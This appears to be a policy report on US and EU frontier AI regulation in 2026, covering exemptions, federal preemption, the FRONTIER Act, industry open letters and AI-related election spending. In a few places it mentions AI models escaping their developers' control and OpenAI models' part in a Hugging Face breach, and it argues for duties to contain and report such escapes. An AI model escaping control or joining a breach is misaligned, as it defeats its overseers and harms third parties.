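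Legislators had a reason for the delay, since a provider may not have kept the records needed to document an old model. The gap also shrinks as companies replace their products. But because a developer's further training counts as part of the same model's life cycle, a company might argue that a much stronger version it trained in 2026 is still the model it released in July 2025. If that argument succeeded, the grace period would be a loophole for the new version, which could carry all the risks the Act addresses. The Commission could prevent this by stating that the extra time covers only the version on sale before the deadline.

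Postponing a duty has the same effect as a temporary exemption. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. According to Slaughter and May, those standards had still not appeared as of September 2026.

### Objections to closing exemptions

Broad rules, such as the EU's rule on foreign output, can leave companies unsure whether the law covers them. Slaughter and May's lawyers point out that if someone used an Indian company's system to make a picture and then shared it on European social media, the Act might apply to the company. The Commission has stated that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use should not be enough by itself, but other guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not protect the provider. Some companies may respond by withholding features from Europe.

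This is a serious objection to vague rules, but vague exemptions cause the same problem. A developer in California cannot be sure when internal use becomes "extensive", so clearer wording would help the company as well as the public. Harmless research also needs protection, which a law can provide by leaving small training runs outside its scope and limiting the requirements for large ones to measures that address the danger, such as containing the model and reporting escapes.

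Another objection, that developers will move abroad, is weak for duties that depend on where a company sells its product, because the company would have to give up its customers there to avoid them. Companies sometimes apply a local rule worldwide. Anthropic adopted text marking for its models globally and linked the decision to the EU Act, although Slaughter and May's lawyers suspect it did so globally because running a separate European version would have taken too much computing power. The objection is stronger for internal use, which a company can move without losing customers. A state or an EU country therefore has less power over internal use than the US federal government, because most of the leading developers are based in the US.

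Detailed rules also go out of date. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the duty in the statute and letting officials update the figures. The FRONTIER Act would do this, but officials could only raise the figures. Yet the bill requires them to consider improvements in training methods when they review the thresholds every two years, and such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it.

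Regulators may lack the staff to use new powers. California has one AI science adviser, and a longer list of duties would not give that person more time. Audits shift much of the work and cost to developers, but they need qualified auditors who are independent of the industry, and there may not be enough. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report on the market for auditors every year. Staff shortages are a good reason to begin with registration and incident reports, which officials can use without testing every model. They are a weaker reason to exempt a dangerous activity, because the exemption would prevent officials from acting even if they knew about the danger.

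Some people would rely on voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026. The companies agreed to its terms far faster than Congress passes laws. If they publish useful results from their audits and reviews, legislators will have evidence about which checks work. But the accord covers only six companies, and the laboratory with investors but no product has promised nothing. A company that signed can also abandon its promises without a legal penalty if they become too expensive. The EU's code of practice is a better use of voluntary rules, because a company that refuses to sign must still meet the duties in the Act.

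### How preemption can create exemptions

A federal law can create a gap by overriding state requirements without replacing them. Lawyers call a federal standard a ceiling if states may not impose stricter rules and a floor if they may. The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act originally supported a ceiling, but one of them now wants a floor.

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November 2026 outline |
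|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports | Rules less protective than the federal ones |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | No end date announced |
| Could a state go further? | Not on model development | Not in those three areas | Yes |
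| Support from sponsors | Both | Both | Trahan; Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December |

The June draft could have displaced all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would have preserved general state laws and state power over activities at or after a model's deployment. Internal use comes before deployment, so states would have lost power over the activity that federal officials find hardest to see.

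The July bill is narrower but has no end date. Trahan's office confirms that the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. But the clause would create exemptions in three ways.

The clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the bill's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that can attack power grids would have no duties under the bill, and California could not lower its own threshold to make the company disclose the risk. California's law doesn't cover this model today either, but the state can still change that.

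Raising the federal threshold would widen the gap. If officials raised it to 10^27 operations, federal duties would stop applying to a model trained with 5 × 10^26. The model would still qualify as a frontier model under today's state laws, but the states could no longer enforce their rules on disclosure, audits and incidents.

The bill's timing could also leave a gap. Large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks, but the preemption clause has no matching delay. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked Congress in a comment on Capitol Releases to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence to the bill.

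### Ceiling or floor

Companies have good reasons to want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it. Frontier laws are a weaker example because they apply to few companies and the three states use very similar wording.

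CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of displacing three laws for frontier developers.

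A ceiling would not necessarily weaken regulation at first. The FRONTIER Act would close several existing gaps because its rules on internal use and on incidents that begin in tests are stricter than the states' rules. The main danger comes later, when technology changes and states can no longer respond. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he said in the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected even to a three-year freeze on state action.

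A federal floor would let states fill new gaps, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose federal law gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, and a state requires a report within 24 hours, but only from companies with over $500 million in revenue. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might strike down the state's rule because it exempts smaller companies. Comparing them duty by duty would keep both deadlines, the state's for large companies and the federal one for everyone else. Trahan's final text should therefore specify a duty-by-duty comparison.

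The federal government has also tried to restrain state AI laws without passing a statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

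Political pressure can work even if those legal theories fail. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason the bill failed. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to introduce the bill again.

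### Prospects in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act is likely to pass before then. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act between its referral to committee on 23 July and early September, and the bill's sponsors have since begun to disagree about its contents. Ted Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act in the last weeks of the session, but Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that Congress certainly could not pass a broader AI bill before the November elections and probably could not in the weeks after them.

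The next Congress will be more favourable to a federal floor. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup adds that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing and audits with its own floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

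Passing a law will still require Republican votes. If the Senate keeps its filibuster rule, most bills need 60 votes there, four more than the Democrats have. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. In its March 2026 legislative framework, his administration asked Congress to displace burdensome state laws and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). A bill that kept the strictest state laws and gave the Commerce Department new powers would conflict with the administration's request to displace state laws, and perhaps with its opposition to a new regulator.

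A compromise might combine a floor for catastrophic risk with a ceiling on other AI rules, or keep the July bill's ceiling but let it expire. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and each can adopt its own frontier AI law until Congress passes a preemption law.

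## Campaigns for and against closing exemptions

Most campaigners ask for broad measures, such as compulsory audits or a pause in development, that would close several exemptions at once. Their opponents often ask for a single national law, which could prevent states from closing exemptions themselves.

### Who campaigns

Safety groups differ in how much they ask for. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits for every frontier developer, which would presumably include a well-funded lab with no revenue. Irreplaceable, a newer group, wants to halt all frontier development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December the group began a campaign costing at least $1 million, in the style of the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. State legislators campaign too. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint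 Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three frontier AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot to us all".

Open-source organisations such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have relied mainly on lobbying and open letters, often alongside much larger companies.

People and companies in the AI industry also finance two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future backs candidates who want one national framework instead of rules that vary by state, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First wants stricter regulation. Its co-founder Brad Carson told CNBC that "you can't just release [AI models] into the wild with no government concern".

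### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

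The tactic was to show agreement among rivals. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so this was not simply a protest by staff against their managers.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. A company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful competitors, so they wanted a way to verify that everyone had slowed down together. The statement named no exemption, but companies automate AI research by using models internally, and a government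 could hardly control the pace of that work without rules covering internal use.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training "partly in response" to the letter. The dates suggest the incidents mattered more. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had halted its cyber tests five days before the letter appeared, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach itself had forced his company to pause training. The letter may still have made later pauses easier to justify.

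OpenAI as a company also endorsed the letter's aim and offered to help with work led by the US government, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. The offer committed it to very little. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September dealt mainly with auditors rather than tools for slowing development. Representative Trahan's November outline for the FRONTIER Act comes closer, since it would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. But she announced it after the letter, the breach and an election, and no public evidence shows which of them persuaded her.

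### The open-weights letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter published on 24 July with 25 signatories, was meant to prevent new restrictions. Kimi K3 had just come out, and the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI and Google were not among the original signatories, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out, but both joined within days. Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted the letter in his first post on X.

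On 4 August, eleven days after the letter, White House officials told companies that the new testing framework would exempt open-weight models. The Straits Times called this a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models.

The signatories had not asked for that exemption, although it looks like a quick victory for them, and the text published by Microsoft is favourable towards "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Officials had other reasons to leave open models out. The administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and Trump was due to meet President Xi in less than two months. A voluntary American programme could not have compelled Moonshot to submit Kimi K3 anyway. The letter signalled to officials that most of the industry opposed restrictions, but without records of their discussions, outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced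 them.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future told the Federal Election Commission that it received $50.3 million between 15 August and 31 December 2025. The network claimed $125 million for the second half of that year, NOTUS reported, but this figure included affiliated groups and nonprofits. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, $75 million of it from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

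On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for elections.

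The table combines two counts. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarises CNBC's analysis of official filings up to 20 October. The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article that relies partly on Public First's own figures.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First and other pro-safeguard groups |
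|---|---|---|
| Spent on primaries, to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent on general-election races, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total for the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (Public First only) |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 (Public First only) |

The official records are incomplete. Citation Needed notes that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

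The most expensive contest was the June primary in which Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him, and a group in the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost by 35 per cent to 39 despite the larger spending on his side, though he might also have lost if neither group had spent anything.

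His defeat may still have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI laws, but it also hurt the industry. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees complained. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favoured regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

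Both networks then largely avoided close races, and Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate therefore mainly reflects its choice of safe seats. In South Carolina, where a normally safe Republican seat was in danger, two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

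The advertisements often weren't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Someone who voted for either man on that basis expressed no view about AI law. Donors also couldn't count on the candidates they backed to take their side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

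### What the result showed

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. These results give politicians of both parties evidence that criticising the industry is politically safe, and perhaps popular.

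The result is much weaker evidence of which rules people want, since nobody voted on whether New York should define "extensively". The question that produced the 56 per cent figure combined AI with data centres, so it would count voters angry about electricity bills along with those worried about escaped agents. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler acknowledge in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats also had strong national support for reasons unrelated to technology.

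The election changed who will write the next bills. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the House. But they need far more votes to pass a bill than Leading the Future's allies need to block one.

### Are rules on open models an attack on competitors?

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve their own interests. Here, closed-model companies would support safety rules that make it harder for competitors to publish open models. They have a commercial motive, because customers who can download a good model for free have less reason to pay for a closed one. Mandatory tests could also hurt open developers more than closed ones, since an open model that fails is harder to fix.

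The companies' behaviour fits this theory only partly. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, yet they signed the open-weights letter, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Their signatures may not mean much. Fortune (2026) reported that, a day before the letter appeared, Brockman indicated to journalists that he opposed a ban on Chinese models but avoided saying so directly.

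Anthropic has supported rules that would burden it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. According to 404 Media, Amodei has also pointed out that Anthropic did not support SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the largest laboratories. A company trying to crush start-ups would have wanted the bill to cover them. In the post Anthropic published, he opposed a ban on Chinese open models, though he recognised that it would protect American AI companies from competition.

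Supporters of openness have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the letter's first signatories, and its two founders gave Leading the Future $50 million.

A self-interested argument can still be sound. A developer cannot recall published weights, for example, and this is true whether Anthropic or a university says it. A company's motive is a reason to check the details it could turn to its advantage, such as the capability level at which testing begins and who pays for the tests. A $2 million test would take a fifth of a start-up's $10 million budget but would be a minor expense for Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute has no model to sell, so its measurements are more useful for judging these arguments than either side's motives.

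### Is it futile to campaign on a technical exemption?

Polls show concern about AI in general, not about exemptions. In September, 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. A CNBC survey found that 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced development until Congress passed rules, while 32 per cent did not. Probably few respondents had heard of structured testing or the one-third rule.

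Yet exemptions can change when a scandal draws attention to them. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported US intelligence findings about Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting such chips to Chinese developers through foreign data centres, which Lau and colleagues describe as addressing a loophole. However, the public was following the story because of a suspected spy, not because of export law. Officials had also probably begun drafting the rule before the story broke, since eighteen days is very short for such a complicated rule.

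The best-documented changes happened with little public attention. In California, an Assembly committee recorded that opponents' concerns had led legislators to weaken SB 53, which is much stronger evidence of influence than the fact that a law changed after a campaign. A few well-informed people can therefore alter a technical provision without the public noticing, which favours those with the resources to follow every draft, usually the companies.

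### Broad and narrow demands

A demand to pause advanced AI development is easy to explain, and more voters support it than oppose it. A pause would restrict training that current laws do not. But the legislation would have to pass the Senate and survive a probable veto, and advocates would lose allies such as the laboratory employees who want only the option of a pause. Legislators would also have to define "advanced". If they used a threshold of 10^26 operations, developers could keep distilling strong models below it, and campaigners would have to argue about thresholds again.

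Defining "extensive" internal use would cost far less. A few lawyers could draft the text, and New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to adopt it by regulation. But it is hard to raise money or fill a public meeting for such a cause, and even complete success would change little, because the word affects only when a company must review its risks.

Campaigns would achieve more with some narrow demands, such as a duty to report any model that escapes its developer's control, even if nobody is hurt. This would take one amendment to SB 53, and campaigners could explain it in a sentence by describing the Hugging Face breach. Opponents would probably resist the change, since they already persuaded California to require actual harm.

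Broad campaigns might help narrow ones by keeping AI in the news and making audits look moderate by comparison, but nobody appears to have measured this. One organisation would struggle to run both kinds of campaign. If Irreplaceable told its supporters that only a halt could keep them safe, it would find it awkward to ask them to see a better reporting form as a success.
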